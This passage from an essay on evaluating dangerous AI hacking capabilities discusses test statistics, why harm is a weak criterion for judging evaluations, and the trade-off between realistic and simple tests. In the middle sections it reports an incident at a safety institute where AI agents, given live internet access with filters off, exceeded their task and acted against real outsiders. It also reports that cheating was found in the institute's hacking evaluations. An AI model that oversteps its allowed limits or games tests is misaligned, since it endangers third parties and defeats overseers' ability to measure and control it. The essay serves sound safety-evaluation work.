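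Two false alarms for every real one may be acceptable if a false alarm leads to a few weeks of further testing and a miss could kill thousands of people. The 98.6% is less impressive than it looks, since someone who called every model safe without testing would be right 90% of the time. A model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test and a 1.4% chance if the test clears it.

These figures change as models improve, even if the test stays equally accurate.

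| Share of models that are dangerous | Alarms that are right | All-clears that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 82% | 89% |
| 80% | 95% | 67% |

A test's all-clears could become much less reliable as more models become dangerous, even if its record was excellent when few were. Developers also don't know what share of dangerous models their tests catch. If a test caught nine of ten known dangerous models, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. Researchers haven't independently shown even ten models to be dangerous in the field.

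### Why harm is a poor criterion

Waiting to see which models cause severe harm is a poor way to test an evaluation, because such harm is too rare to show much. Suppose a safe model leaves the yearly chance of a major attack at 1%, while a dangerous one raises it to 3%. The chance of ten years without an attack is 90% with the safe model and 74% with the dangerous one, so such a decade would barely help to tell them apart.

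Smaller harms are more common, but the records of them are incomplete. A company may never notice a break-in, or may not report it. Even when it reports the attack, it usually can't tell whether the attackers used AI, or which model. Researchers may also not know what to look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

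The hardest problem is that evaluations can change the outcome they are meant to predict. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. If the public never gets access to a model, the harm it has caused can't show whether the company was right about what the public would have done with it.

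Safeguards can make an accurate test look worse than useless if developers apply them only to high-scoring models. Suppose that, without safeguards, high-scoring models would cause an average of ten incidents each and low-scoring models would cause one. Developers then add safeguards to the high-scoring models that prevent 95% of their incidents. Those models now cause an average of half an incident each, while the low-scoring models still cause one. Higher scores are therefore associated with fewer incidents because developers acted on the test results.

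Incidents are still valuable evidence that an evaluation missed a dangerous capability. If a model that a developer had cleared made a serious attack possible, the developer was wrong to rule out that capability, however accurate evaluations are on average. To check whether high scores predict real capability, researchers need an outcome that safeguards haven't altered, such as how well the model without safeguards attacks a network whose owner has agreed to the test.

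### What realism cost AISI

Removing safeguards and making a test realistic can endanger people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. It gave AI agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

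AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, so they aren't independent evidence of how often a model would do this. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The investigation found no real-world harm from the actions, partly because people outside AISI were cautious, but AISI said several cases came close to causing harm.

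Some of the causes were faults in the test. In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits. But agents also went outside their limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch runs live. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

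AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring that could block an agent's actions, and a review of its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made all three changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. Internet access now needs a specific justification. The extra realism therefore left AISI unable to run some of its most important tests for about two months.

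Outside experts objected more to the lack of purpose-built monitoring than to the open internet. Scientific American quotes Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, as calling the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he had reservations about the monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also reached outside systems, for different reasons, and Martin saw the lack of monitoring as the common factor.

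Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues for keeping some internet access because real attackers use it. A model without it might fail at a task that an attacker could complete, and the developer would underestimate the risk. That is a good reason to provide the parts of the internet that matter to the task. AISI's agents needed tools, which testers could put in a closed library. Researchers could check whether models do worse with the library than with closely supervised access to live sites. If the scores hardly differ, the open internet adds danger without making the test more informative.

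### Realistic tests or simple ones

A realistic test is most valuable when researchers have little evidence about what a simple test predicts. It can reveal obstacles that a question set leaves out, and it is harder to game.

But realistic tests usually produce fewer results. If a model solves half of 400 short tasks, the margin of error on its success rate is about 5 percentage points. If it succeeds in five of ten attempts on a simulated network, the margin is about 31 points, and the ten attempts cover only one network. Long transcripts are also harder to check. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so testers can't simply count the successes.

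Noise of this kind limits how well even a very relevant test can predict. Its effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models:

observed correlation = correlation without noise in the scores × √reliability

A realistic test can predict field results less well than a simple, less relevant test if its scores are noisier. Suppose the realistic test would correlate at 0.8 with field results if its scores had no noise, but its reliability is only 0.4. Its observed correlation would then be about 0.51. A simple test with a noise-free correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.95 would reach about 0.58. Averaging four independent runs of the realistic test would raise its reliability to about 0.73 and its correlation to about 0.68, higher than the simple test's, but at four times the cost.

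Researchers also have to calibrate a simple test by learning what field results usually go with each score. A developer can then correct for a test whose scores are always too low, as with the three invented models that scored 2%, 4% and 6% but broke into ten times as many networks as those scores suggested. Developers can use a calibrated test on every new model, and on several versions of the software around it, without exposing anyone to an agent on the live internet.

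The relationship between test scores and trial results may not last if developers train on the test, nearly all models reach the top score, or a new model solves the tasks in a different way. Researchers need realistic trials to calibrate the test, and have to repeat them to notice when it has stopped working. Righetti's plan handles this reasonably well for models that stay on a company's servers, because simple tests can guide each release and the trials can correct them later. For a model whose weights the company is about to publish, the realistic trial should come first, because a correction six months later would be too late.
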